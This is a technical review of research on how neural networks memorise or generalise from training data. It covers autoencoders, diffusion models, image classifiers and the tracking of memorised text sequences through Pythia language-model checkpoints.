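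*Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (2026) examines how the results of repeatedly applying an autoencoder to its own output change during training. The training data come from the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism. At any moment in training, each input is a fixed point, is part of a cycle, or moves toward one or the other. The paper relates fixed points and attractors to compression inside the network, which again suggests that an attractor can stand for many inputs.

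### Spiky and balanced representations

A denoising autoencoder receives a training example with random noise added and must output the clean original. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, analysed a two-layer version:

h = ReLU(W₁ᵀx),  output = W₂h

They prove that when the network has at least as many hidden units as training examples, and the examples all point away from one another, the loss has a local minimum at which the weights contain scaled copies of the examples:

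W₁ = W₂ = (r₁x₁, r₂x₂, …, rₙxₙ, 0, …, 0)

Without weight decay, rᵢ = 1/√(‖xᵢ‖² + σ²), where σ is the size of the noise. Suppose three examples of length 1 point in directions 120 degrees apart, and σ = 0.2. Then each r is about 0.98. The first example's dot product with its own column is 0.98, and its dot products with the other two columns are −0.49, which ReLU turns into 0. Its representation is therefore (0.98, 0, 0), and the output is about 0.96 times the example. Zhang, Li and colleagues call this kind of representation spiky, because nearly all the activity is in one unit.

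When there are many similar examples and far fewer units, there is another local minimum, where the columns of W₁ are the main directions of variation within each group of examples. An input then activates several units at moderate strength, which makes its representation balanced. The researchers confirmed both patterns by training networks on photographs of faces. The columns of W₁ were recognisable as the individual faces when the network was trained on five photographs, and captured general features of the collection when it was trained on 10,000.

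Their theory also covers a mixed case, in which exact duplicates get their own columns and the rest of the network learns shared directions. This agrees with Jermyn's result for the repeated example, though the two networks and datasets are quite different.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. In a space with d dimensions, at most d + 1 vectors can all point away from one another, so the maximum in the plane is three examples. Zhang, Li and colleagues say that similar conclusions hold more generally. The proof also shows that the memorising minimum exists, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will find it. Replacing a column rᵢxᵢ with two copies, each divided by √2, would spread the spike over two units without changing the output or the total squared weight. How spiky a stored example looks therefore depends partly on the optimiser. The researchers cite evidence that Adam, a widely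 used optimiser, tends to produce the single-column version.

They then looked for spikes in large image generators by measuring the standard deviation of the activations in a middle layer. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) has a standard deviation of 0.43, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has the same length, has a standard deviation of 0. In three pretrained models, including Stable Diffusion, this measure separated memorised images from new ones almost perfectly, with scores between 0.987 and 0.998 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the new images correctly identified 91% to 98% of the memorised ones.

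They also tried to change an image's style by adding the average representation of that style to a middle layer. Newly invented images changed smoothly as they added more of it, but memorised ones stayed almost the same and then changed abruptly. Both results suggest that large models represent memorised images differently. However, the memorised and invented images were different pictures, which could explain some of the contrast. Retraining a model without the memorised images would distinguish between the two explanations.

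### Diffusion models as associative memories

An associative memory recovers a stored pattern from a damaged copy. The classic example is the Hopfield network, which assigns an energy to every possible state and moves to lower-energy states until it reaches a local minimum, called an attractor. Ideally the attractors are the stored patterns, but too many patterns interfere with each other and create spurious attractors. *Memorisation and forgetting in a learning Hopfield neural network* (2025) shows that even in a network designed to store patterns, the attractors that form during learning need not coincide with the training vectors, so researchers need a separate method to match them up.

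Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in small steps. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, treat this process as an attempt to recall a memory. If a model learned the training images perfectly, then at noise variance s its denoising steps would move downhill on the energy

E(x) = −2s log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2s)

where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ. This has the same form as the energy of a modern relative of the Hopfield network. In one dimension, with training examples at −1 and 1, a variance of 0.5 gives two low points, near −0.96 and 0.96. If the variance is above 1, the only low point is at 0, which is not a training example. This is a spurious state.

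As the noise approaches zero, however, the formula has a low point at every training example, no matter how many there are. A model that followed it exactly would always copy training examples. When trained models do something else, it must be because they only approximate the formula.

Pham, Raya and colleagues trained diffusion models on subsets of four image collections and sorted the generated images into three types. A memorised image has near-duplicates both in the training set and among the other generated images. A spurious image has near-duplicates only among the generated ones. A generalised image has neither. As the training set grew, memorised images became rarer and generalised ones more common, with a small peak of spurious images in between. One spurious image was a shirt with a single sleeve, which the model produced repeatedly although the training set had no such shirt.

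*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) reports that spurious images were most common when the training set had 4,896 photographs of churches or 7,724 of clothing. Wider networks made the transition at larger training sets. Memorised images initially had the largest basins, but these shrank as the dataset grew, and generalised images had almost none. With enough data, the training examples stopped being separate low points and became part of a nearly flat region that also contained new images.

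The boundaries between the types depend on the chosen distance thresholds, and generating twice as many images revealed more spurious ones. In three of the four collections, the energy, as a function of the image rather than the weights, was more sharply curved around memorised images than around generalised ones. In the fourth, CIFAR-10, the measurements overlapped heavily. In Stable Diffusion, the researchers examined only selected candidates because searching the whole training set for duplicates would have taken too much computation.

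### Recovery of training text and unseen text

*Language Diffusion Models are Associative Memories Capable of Retrieving Unseen Data* (Pham, Zaki and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to text and compared training sequences with unseen ones throughout. Its models, with 24 million to 384 million weights, learn to restore sentences in which random words or word pieces have replaced some of the originals.

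They first analysed a simpler network of units that can only be +1 or −1. Each unit takes the sign of a weighted sum of the others. The margin M measures how far this sum is on the correct side of zero for a given training example. The contribution of that example to a weight update is proportional to

1 − tanh(M)

This is 0.24 when M is 1 and 0.005 when M is 3. Training therefore mostly widens the smallest margins, and a wider margin lets more units flip before recovery fails. Basins form as a by-product of predicting each unit from the others. As the number of examples per unit grows, the largest possible margin shrinks, and so do the basins.

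The language models behaved similarly. After training on a small fraction of the data, they restored damaged training sentences perfectly but often altered words in unseen sentences, including undamaged ones. With more data, the recovery rate fell for training sentences and rose for unseen ones until the two were equal. The largest model needed the most data to reach this point.

Pham, Zaki and colleagues warn that a high recovery rate for an unseen sentence doesn't prove that the sentence has a basin, since the model may just be good at predicting missing words. When the model failed to restore the original word, it often chose a reasonable alternative, which the measure counts as an error. Recovery from damage also doesn't show how likely the model is to produce a sentence from pure noise. But the comparison with unseen text does show when recovery stops being specific to the training data.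 At the largest dataset sizes, the average recovery rate no longer distinguished training sentences from unseen ones.

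## Experiments that separate memorisation from generalisation

Researchers can tell memorisation from generalisation by comparing training examples with unseen ones, as in the experiments on damaged sentences. They can also remove the patterns from the data or leave out a single example.

### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every training image in a standard dataset a random label. A network with 1.6 million weights learned all the random labels, but its accuracy on new images was 9.78%, about chance for ten classes. With the true labels, the same network fitted the training set perfectly and got 85.75% of new images right. A larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels for about a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Training on random labels took only a few times longer than training on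 true ones.

The networks' ability to fit randomly labelled training images was a problem for explanations of generalisation based on limits to what a network can represent. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains, if these networks could represent only simple functions, they would have made many errors on those images. But the experiment shows only that a network can memorise a whole dataset, not that it does so when there are patterns to learn.

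In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared how networks learn real data and noise. They trained a network 100 times from different starting weights, for one pass through the data, and recorded which of 1,000 examples it got right. With real data, many examples were consistently right or consistently wrong. When they replaced the images with noise, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise later.

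Networks trained on random labels do more than store individual examples. When Arpit and colleagues kept the real images and randomised only the labels, some examples were still easier to fit than chance would predict, which suggests that the network was using shared patterns. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training on random labels can help a network learn a later task with new images, but can hurt if the network's later layers become too specialised.

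### Leaving an example out

For real examples, researchers can use Feldman's leave-out score, which compares accuracy on an example with and without it in the training set. Measuring this directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) instead trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each image was therefore in the training set of about 1,400 networks and missing from about 600, so they could estimate every image's score from the same networks.

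With invented results for two photographs, the calculation looks like this:

| Photograph | Correct when included | Correct when left out | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical cat | 1,386 of 1,400 (0.99) | 582 of 600 (0.97) | 0.02 |
| A cat mostly hidden by a curtain | 1,330 of 1,400 (0.95) | 90 of 600 (0.15) | 0.80 |

About 32% of the ImageNet photographs had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them from training reduced accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points when the same number of random photographs were removed, so the memorised photographs were more useful than average.

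Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which one memorised training image greatly improved accuracy on one test image of the same class. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Removing the training images in these pairs reduced accuracy on the paired test images from 72% to 45%. This accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%. Most of the paired images looked alike, and most of the affected test images depended on only one training image.

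This is strong evidence that ordinary classifiers keep specific information about some training examples, but not that they do so for every example, since about two thirds of ImageNet scored below 0.3. However, when the dataset contains near-duplicates, an example can score low even though the network has stored it. Suppose a network classifies an unusual photograph correctly whenever it has trained on at least one of two identical copies, and always gets it wrong otherwise. When one copy is left out, the other is still in the training set 70% of the time, so each copy scores only 0.3.

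The average score over the training set is roughly the gap between training and test accuracy, because an image left out of training is in effect a test image.

### Gradients that add up

Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed a reason why networks learn patterns before exceptions. Suppose the gradient of each of two examples has two parts of equal length, one that both examples share and one that is specific to the example. The total is

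specific part of A + 2 × shared part + specific part of B

so the step is twice as long in the shared direction. With 1,000 such examples, it would be 1,000 times as long in the shared direction as in any specific one. As the network fits the shared pattern, the shared part of the gradient shrinks, and the specific parts make up more of each step.

Chatterjee and Zielinski measure how well the gradients agree with a quantity they call coherence:

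α = ‖average gradient‖² / average of ‖gradient‖²

α is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 1/m if m gradients of equal length are all at right angles to each other. Multiplying α by m gives roughly the number of examples that each example helps in one step, including itself.

In the paper's illustration, each of four examples has a gradient with a component of 1 in a shared direction and 1 in a direction of its own. The average gradient has a component of 1 in the shared direction and ¼ in each of the four individual directions, so its squared length is 1 + 4/16 = 1.25. Each example's gradient has a squared length of 2. Coherence (α) is therefore 1.25/2 = 0.625, and each example helps 4 × 0.625 = 2.5 examples, counting itself. Without the shared direction, α would be 0.25 and each example would help only itself.

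Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on ImageNet and measured coherence, the average number of images helped by a training step on one image, in samples of 50,000. With real photographs, coherence peaked at about 40 and was about 20 while most of the learning took place. With random pixels instead of photographs, it usually stayed below 5.

That experiment randomised the images. The evidence from randomising labels is less direct. Chatterjee randomised the labels of 25%, 50% or 75% of a set of handwritten digits and found that the network learned the correctly labelled digits faster. Estimates from a sample of 400 gradients suggested that these digits also contributed more to the early fall in loss, but Chatterjee called the statistical significance modest.

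In AlexNet, an older image network, random images also reached a value of about 40, although real photographs reached more than twice that. Chatterjee and Zielinski attribute the high value for random images to averaging over layers, because in the first layer it was close to 1. They also prove that high coherence limits the gap between training and test loss, but acknowledge that the limit is extremely loose. The limit depends on coherence, α, through the factor √(2(1 − α)). Even at the peak for ResNet-50, α was only 40/50,000 = 0.0008, so this factor was almost the same as it would be with no coherence. The theorem therefore can't explain the measured difference between real and random images.

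Changing the training method provides better evidence. At each step, Chatterjee and Zielinski computed the gradient for each of three groups of images and moved each weight by the median of the three values instead of the average. An unusual gradient from one image affects only one group, so it usually has little effect on the median. When noise replaced half the photographs in a dataset, this method fitted the remaining photographs but not the noise, while ordinary training fitted both.

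On real photographs, however, the median method still reached almost 100% training accuracy, and the gap between training and test accuracy fell only from 47 to 43 percentage points. Since this gap roughly equals the average leave-out score, the network must still have memorised a great deal. Unusual photographs may share enough with other images that the median does not filter out their gradients.

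### Whether memorisation has to come first

Morris and colleagues measure memorisation as the number of extra bits a trained model saves when compressing an example, compared with a reference model that stands for general knowledge. For random strings, there is no general knowledge to subtract. Each of their strings had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

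As models were trained on more strings, the total information stored increased and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight, so a model with a million weights could store about 5,100 strings in full. With 50,000 strings, it could store an average of only 72 bits of each. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for the weights raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision did not go into storage.

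When models were trained on ordinary text, their loss on new text began to improve once the dataset contained more information than they could hold. Morris and colleagues conclude that models memorise until their capacity is full and then begin to generalise. They suggest this may be because a full model has to save space by sharing information between examples.

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, argue for the opposite order. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with 250 tokens in five categories of 50. A token from category M was always followed by one from category N, and a P token by a Q token. Each specific pair occurred at most once in the training data, so a model had to learn the categories to predict new pairs. The three models had two layers with 8-number embeddings,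 four layers with 32-number embeddings, and four layers with 128-number embeddings. (An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at the model's input.)

To see what the models had learned about the space between tokens, Wang and colleagues separately averaged the embeddings of the M tokens and the P tokens, then took 200 points along the line between the two averages. They inserted each point into sentences as if it were a token and measured the probability of an N or a Q token coming next. Within about 550 steps, all three models predicted N near the M end and Q near the P end, and the predictions changed smoothly in between. In the smallest model, this pattern remained until training ended at step 5,000. In the largest, which they trained for 500,000 steps, it had weakened by step 76,000 and later disappeared. Even the average of the M embeddings no longer led the model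 to predict N, although real M tokens still mostly did.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as a collapse in which learning concentrates around the observed points. But these points are tokens, and each M token appeared in about 40 training sequences, so the result doesn't show that individual training examples had their own representations. The line between two averages may also pass far from the real tokens, which would explain how the models could still treat real M tokens correctly.

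Their second experiment tests memory for specific combinations more directly. It used 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Every sequence had one token from each of categories A to E, in that order, with a U token at the beginning or the end. There are 100,000 possible combinations of the A to E tokens, and the training set contained half of them. Without any knowledge of the language, encoding a sequence takes

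6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits

With perfect knowledge of the grammar, it takes

1 + 6 × log₂ 10 = 20.93 bits

where the extra bit gives the position of the U token. Knowing the grammar therefore changes the cost by −14.51 bits. A model can go below this baseline for its training sequences only if it also knows something about which combinations it has seen.

Early in training, the losses on trained and unseen combinations fell together towards the baseline in all three models. In the one-layer model, both stayed close to it. In the two-layer model, they later diverged moderately. In the largest model, with four layers and 64-number embeddings, the loss on trained combinations fell below the baseline while the loss on unseen ones rose far above it. The same pattern appeared with three seeds. Because the training set contained half of all the grammatical sequences, memorising it perfectly could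 lower the loss by only one more bit per sequence. Most of the divergence must therefore have come from worse predictions for unseen combinations. Wang and colleagues used neither weight decay nor dropout, two common ways to limit overfitting, so this late rise in loss may be smaller in ordinary training.

The two sets of results are compatible. Each point on Morris and colleagues' curves is a separate model trained on a different amount of data, whereas Wang and colleagues followed single models through training. A rough calculation suggests that the capacity estimate of 3.6 bits per weight predicts how much Wang and colleagues' models ended up memorising. Recording which combinations were in the training set takes about 100,000 bits, one for each possible combination. Judging by their layer sizes, the three models had roughly 2,000, 30,000 and 200,000 weights, so they could hold about 7,000,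 100,000 and 700,000 bits. This fits the results, in which the smallest model hardly memorised and the largest memorised most. But the largest model learned the grammar first, even though it had plenty of room to memorise. A model therefore doesn't need to use up its capacity before it starts to generalise.

Models sometimes memorise their training set before they generalise. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number. Small models generalised without delay, even when they had enough capacity to memorise the training set. Larger ones fitted the training set first and generalised later, a delay known as grokking. Song and Ye separately measured how long each model took to solve unseen problems and how long it took to fit an equivalent amount of random labels. They used the model size at which these two times crossed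 to predict the size at which grokking began. Across ten primes, the predicted and actual sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although the predictions were typically about 48% too large.

Capacity still matters, because it affects how quickly a model memorises. If f is the fraction of the model's capacity that the random labels would fill, Song and Ye found that fitting them took about

12 × e^(11.1f) epochs

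where an epoch is one pass through the data. This is about 37 epochs when f is 0.1 and about 3,100 when f is 0.5. Larger models therefore memorise a given dataset faster, which can put memorisation ahead of generalisation.

Song and Ye estimated a capacity of 0.785 bits per weight, less than a quarter of Morris and colleagues' figure, so the estimate depends on the task and the training method. Even at this lower rate, Wang and colleagues' largest model would have had room for all 100,000 bits. These tasks are much simpler than ordinary text, so results from them don't show when a language model such as Pythia memorises a particular passage.

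### Two training times in diffusion models

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* that diffusion models avoid copying their training images partly because training stops before they start to. They trained models with about 4 million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

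The models took about 100,000 steps to produce good images, regardless of the number of training photographs, n. They began to copy the training photographs after about 300n steps. With 1,000 photographs, copying would begin at about 300,000 steps, and with 10,000 at about 3 million. With fewer than about 330, copying would begin before the models produced good images.

Repetition alone does not explain why copying begins later in larger datasets. With the usual batch of 512 images, it could, because after 300n steps the model has seen each image about 150,000 times, whatever the value of n. Bonnaire and colleagues tested this by using the whole training set at every step, so that after a given number of steps every model had seen each of its images equally often. Copying still began later in larger datasets, in proportion to n.

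Bonnaire and colleagues attribute the delay to the function the model has to learn. Copying requires a function that changes sharply around each training image, whereas generating new faces requires a smoother one, which networks tend to learn first. They confirmed the two times mathematically in a simplified network that trains only its last layer. Some combinations of weights settle quickly and reduce both training and test loss. Others settle slowly, over a time that grows with n, and reduce the training loss while increasing the test loss.

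The coherent-gradients account suggests a similar scaling. Averaging the gradient over n images divides the part specific to one image by n but leaves any part shared by all the images unchanged.

Making the networks wider shortened both times by the same factor. This result covers only models with 1 million to 16 million weights, and the main experiments used stochastic gradient descent instead of the more common Adam. On artificial data, the two times were also separate with Adam, but both came after far fewer steps. Bonnaire and colleagues also expect that, beyond some dataset size, a network of a given size can't memorise its training images however long it trains. If a model trains on a large dataset and stops between the two times, most of its training images may never leave an individual trace strong enough to affect what it generates.

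### The same behaviour from different representations

Leave-out scores, bits per weight and copied images are all evidence from a model's outputs. They can show that a network has memorised an example, but not where it stores the information or how it represents the example.

Suppose the last hidden layer of a network has two units, h₁ and h₂. It represents ordinary cats as (1, 0) and ordinary trucks as (−1, 0). One training photograph shows a cat but has the label "truck". A network could fit it in at least two ways:

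| | Representation of the mislabelled cat | Truck score |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | (−1, 0) | −h₁ |
| Network 2 | (1, 1) | −h₁ + 2h₂ |

Both networks give the mislabelled cat photograph a truck score of 1, the same as a real truck, and give ordinary cats a score of −1. If both would classify the photograph as a cat after training without it, the leave-out test can't distinguish them. But only Network 2 has a data point feature for the photograph in this layer. In Network 1, the earlier layers have moved the photograph's representation among those of the trucks.

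Feldman and Zhang ran an experiment that can distinguish these cases. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the last layer, and trained thousands of new last layers, each on a random 70% of the images. In Network 1, a new last layer trained without the photograph would still label it "truck". In Network 2, it would probably label it "cat", because no other image would train it to use h₂.

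When Feldman and Zhang retrained the whole network each time, 18,099 images had a leave-out score above 0.25. When they retrained only the last layer, 38 did. The real network was therefore much more like Network 1. Feldman and Zhang conclude that by the last hidden layer, most memorised images already had representations close to those of other images with the same label. The information specific to the memorised images must have been mainly in the weights of earlier layers, although the experiment doesn't show which ones. An example can strongly affect the weights without having a distinctive representation at the layer researchers examine.

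The leave-out score also provides little evidence about whether a representation is reproducible, because it averages over many runs. Feldman and Zhang found that largely the same images needed memorising across separate sets of runs, and even across different architectures. But the score would be the same even if one run handled an image as Network 1 does and another handled it as Network 2 does. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) avoids this averaging by measuring the representations inside individual networks as they train.

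## Individual text sequences followed through language-model training

A leave-out score compares finished networks, so it can't show when a network memorised an example or whether later training nearly erased it. Some language models come with saved checkpoints and their full training data, so researchers can follow a single passage through training. Eichin and colleagues did this by calculating, at a series of checkpoints, what would raise or lower the loss on a passage.

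### Sensitivity, update size and alignment

One AdamW step is a sum of parts. Each training sequence in the batch contributes one part, and there is one more for the running average of earlier gradients and another for weight decay. Let u be the amounts that one of these parts subtracts from the weights. Let Φ be the gradient of the loss on a sequence x, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones, as in the exact path kernel. This part of the step then changes the loss on x by

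−Φ · u = −‖Φ‖ × ‖u‖ × cos(Φ, u)

and the changes from all the parts add up to the total change in the loss. The first factor, ‖Φ‖, is the sensitivity: how strongly the loss on x reacts when the weights move. The second is the size of the update. The cosine is the alignment, which is positive if this part of the step lowers the loss on x, negative if it raises it, and 0 if the two directions are unrelated.

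In the four-weight network, for example, a step on C from the starting weights would have a size of 0.056. A's sensitivity averages about 4.5 along that step, and the alignment is almost exactly −1 because C's update moves the weights in the opposite direction to A's. The step would therefore raise the loss on A by about 4.5 × 0.056 = 0.25. If C's update had the same size but an alignment of 0, A's loss would not change.

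Much of the study concerns self-alignment, the alignment between a sequence and its own update. In plain gradient descent with tiny steps, self-alignment would always be 1. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, which changes the direction of the step. If a sequence has a gradient of 1 for each of two weights, and their typical gradients are 0.1 and 1, its update is 10 times as large for the first weight as for the second, and self-alignment falls to 0.77. With a billion weights, it can fall much further.

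### Four groups of sequences

Eichin and colleagues studied six Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights. EleutherAI released these models with many checkpoints and the training data in its original order, so that others could study training. The results below are for the one-billion-weight model unless otherwise noted.

Their test for memorisation gives the model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and lets it continue, always choosing the most probable next token. The sequence passes if the next 32 tokens all match the original. Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, had divided such sequences into those with many copies in the training data, those with a predictable pattern, and those with neither. Eichin and colleagues filtered out predictable patterns and computer code, then sampled 32 sequences for each of four groups:

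| Group | Copies in the training data | Passes the test in the final model |
|---|---|---|
| Recited | more than 5 | yes |
| Recollected | 5 or fewer | yes |
| Duplicated control | more than 5 | no |
| Control | 5 or fewer | no |

### When recall appears

Loss fell below the controls' level by step 256 for the recited sequences and by step 1,000 for the recollected ones, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised sequences, almost twice the share for the controls. Its score on a test of basic English grammar levelled off for the first time at about the same point, so memorisation and general skill developed together.

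Complete recall came later, because the test requires 32 correct tokens in a row. If a model gets each token right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it passes only about 38% of the time (0.97³²). A model that suddenly passes the test can therefore have been improving gradually for a long time.

Memory can't easily explain the early gap for the recollected sequences. Pythia trains on text in random order, so even a sequence with five copies had only about a 5% chance of appearing in the first 1,000 steps. Most of the recollected sequences already had a lower loss than the controls before the model had seen them. They must have been easier to predict, or similar to other text the model had seen.

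Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) reached a similar suspicion using a different method in *Guess or Recall?*. They trained small image-recognition networks to identify the type of memorisation from maps of Pythia's attention weights, which show how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. With Prashanth and colleagues' categories, the networks did worst on recollected sequences, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms) of 64.7%. With three categories, non-memorised, guessed (where the prompt largely determines the continuation) and recalled, the lowest score for any category was 89.0%.

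Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorisation after only a few exposures may be an illusion. However, their method examines only attention, so it could miss a difference in the MLP layers, which process each token's position separately. Eichin and colleagues found the strongest self-alignment in those layers, but some of their recollected sequences may be good guesses, because their filter for predictable text was narrower than Dentan and colleagues' definition of guessing.

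### Renewed memories and undisturbed ones

For most of training, self-alignment averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for both control groups. If sensitivity and update size were equal, one exposure would therefore lower the loss on a recited sequence about twice as much as on a control sequence.

Other training data affected the recited and recollected sequences differently. Until step 128, updates from other text also helped the recited sequences. From step 256, those updates worked against the recited sequences, and increasingly so until the end of training. Weight decay also worked against them. For the recollected sequences, alignment with other data stayed close to zero on average. Eichin and colleagues infer that other updates keep overwriting the recited sequences, which need repeated exposure to repair the damage. They infer that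 recollected sequences depend on directions in weight space that other updates barely change.

Recited sequences also had the highest sensitivity but the smallest updates. AdamW produces this combination when a sequence's gradient falls mainly on weights that usually receive large gradients. So recited sequences probably rely on weights that training on much of the other text also changes, which would explain the interference.

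A recited sequence can have the same low loss at two distant checkpoints even though training has partly erased and rewritten its trace many times in between. The trace recovers only because the sequence keeps appearing in the training data. A recollected sequence, by contrast, seems to last because little disturbs it, and these results give no evidence that training would restore it after a disturbance.

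The recollected group had higher self-alignment than the control groups. Both had an average alignment near zero with other data, so that feature is not unique to recollected sequences. Other data can still help or harm individual sequences when the average is near zero.

Another limitation is that Eichin and colleagues included in both memorised groups only sequences that the final model could still produce. If the model had memorised a rare sequence by step 20,000 and lost it by the end, that sequence would count as a control. We therefore can't use the study to estimate what proportion of rare memories survive.

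Weight decay opposed recited sequences mainly in the lowest layers, where the loss on memorised sequences was also most sensitive. This opposition was weaker in larger models, and in the largest ones weight decay helped slightly.

To check their account, Eichin and colleagues used the measurements to predict which of the 128 sequences the final model would memorise. At step 10,000, a linear classifier was right 84.4% of the time using the loss alone and 90.6% with the alignments, sensitivity and update size added. The difference is eight sequences. In the model with 6.9 billion weights, the extra measurements raised accuracy from 77.3% to 88.3%.

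### Limits of the simulated updates

At each Pythia checkpoint, Eichin and colleagues built a batch from text near the end of the training data, added their chosen sequences and calculated the update that would follow. None of these updates took place during Pythia's training, so the results show what an exposure would have done at that point, not what the real exposures did.

The calculation also leaves out part of the optimiser, because the Pythia checkpoints don't include AdamW's running averages. Eichin and colleagues omitted the average of past gradients and estimated the average of squared gradients from 256 other sequences. In Pythia's settings, the current batch contributes only a tenth of the gradient average, so the effect of a real exposure would be spread over many later steps, while other data were also changing the weights.

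With 32 sequences per group, a few unusual ones could shift an average noticeably. An earlier search had listed all the memorised sequences as extractable, but when Eichin and colleagues repeated the test on a sample of them, about 10% to 20% failed. Usually only a few tokens differed, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software. If rounding can change whether a sequence passes, the boundary between memorised and non-memorised sequences is less sharp than a pass-or-fail test makes it appear.

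### Persistence in real training runs

Experiments with real exposures support the idea of renewal. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a language model on simple children's stories and showed it the same story every 40 steps. The model's loss on that story kept falling and rising in large cycles, even late in training, as it learned the story and then partly forgot it.

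*Hubble* (2025) tested forgetting during pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training, by inserting passages into the data at chosen points. Recall peaked when the insertions ended, then declined. It was weaker for passages inserted only early than for those inserted only late.

Forgetting can be slow if some of the old data remains. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compared Comma, a language model, with a version trained further on a new mixture, one third of which came from Comma's original data. When prompted with the openings of documents from the original data, Comma copied at least 50 consecutive tokens from that data in 13.6% of its outputs, and the later version did so in 11.4%. But the original data in the new mixture kept refreshing what the model had memorized, so this result doesn't show how long the memorized text would last without it.

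If memories fade, a model should remember text from late in training better than text from early on. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, instead found that memorised sequences were spread through the training order about as chance would predict. This seems to contradict *Hubble*, but most memorised sequences have many copies in the data, so the position of one copy is weak evidence of when the model last saw the text.

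*Apertus* (2025) found signs of the opposite pattern, with its models remembering books introduced in the first 9 trillion tokens of training somewhat better than those introduced in the next 3 trillion. This is weak evidence about ordinary training because the models used a training loss that skips some tokens to prevent verbatim recall, and their average recall was no higher than the baseline.

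Repetition may also be necessary to form a memory. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, continued training from several Pythia checkpoints and inserted chosen sequences. The models memorised these sequences only after many repetitions, and later checkpoints memorised them more readily than earlier ones. So the strength of the trace an exposure leaves depends partly on what the model has already learned.

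### Looking for the weights that hold a memory

If training leaves a separate trace of each example, we should be able to find the weights that hold it. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, looked for such weights in image classifiers after giving 10% of the training images wrong labels. They reset one layer at a time and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. Because the reset layer was retrained without those images, the information about their wrong labels must also have been in other layers.

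Maini and colleagues then searched for individual units that would change a prediction when switched off. On average, they had to switch off about 5 units for a mislabelled image and about 16 for a correctly labelled one. These units were scattered over many layers. They conclude that a few units are responsible for each memory. Alternatively, the prediction for a mislabelled image may be easier to change because the features the image shares with its true class already favour the correct label.

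Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) tested methods for finding where language models store memorised text in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They made models memorise a new sentence by changing only a small, randomly chosen set of weights, so they knew where to look. When they changed the weights of 0.1% of the units, the best method selected 0.5% of all units, and in three of the four models its selection included more than 80% of the changed ones. This is good evidence that the methods can detect a memory confined to a small set of weights.

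Memories from ordinary training were harder to separate. Chang and colleagues used the same method to choose 0.5% of the units in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, aiming to erase one memorised sequence. Switching these units off lowered the model's accuracy by 57.7 percentage points on that sequence and by 14.7 points on other memorised sequences. Switching off random units had almost no effect. In another model, switching off the units chosen for one postal address often damaged recall of other addresses. Either the method was imprecise or the model used some of the same units for related texts.

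#### Ablations in Pythia

Eichin and colleagues tried to disable memories by zeroing the weights that had contributed most to learning them. They left out the embeddings because changing those also damaged the model's other predictions. When they chose weights using measurements up to step 2,000, zeroing one internal weight in 5,000 left almost no extractable sequences in the final model. With later measurements, one in 50,000 was enough. The smaller ablations raised the loss on the control sequences by less than 0.1.

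These results show that a small set of weights is necessary for recall, but not that each sequence is stored in its own weights. Eichin and colleagues ranked the weights by their combined influence on all 64 memorised sequences, so the ranking favours weights that many sequences share, such as those of a general mechanism for continuing familiar text. Most of the weights they removed were in attention layers, although self-alignment was strongest in MLP layers. Training may therefore store a passage in different weights from those whose removal most easily prevents its recall.

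Disabling a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer, had a similar effect. After Eichin and colleagues disabled one head in the first layer, they could extract only 6 of the 64 memorised sequences from the model, and the loss on the controls rose by about 0.25. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (2024) had also linked memorisation to one head in a much smaller model. The model probably needs this head to retrieve the passages, since one head is unlikely to store them all. Eichin and colleagues found no single head with this effect in models with 1.4 billion weights or more.

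#### Recall that breaks easily

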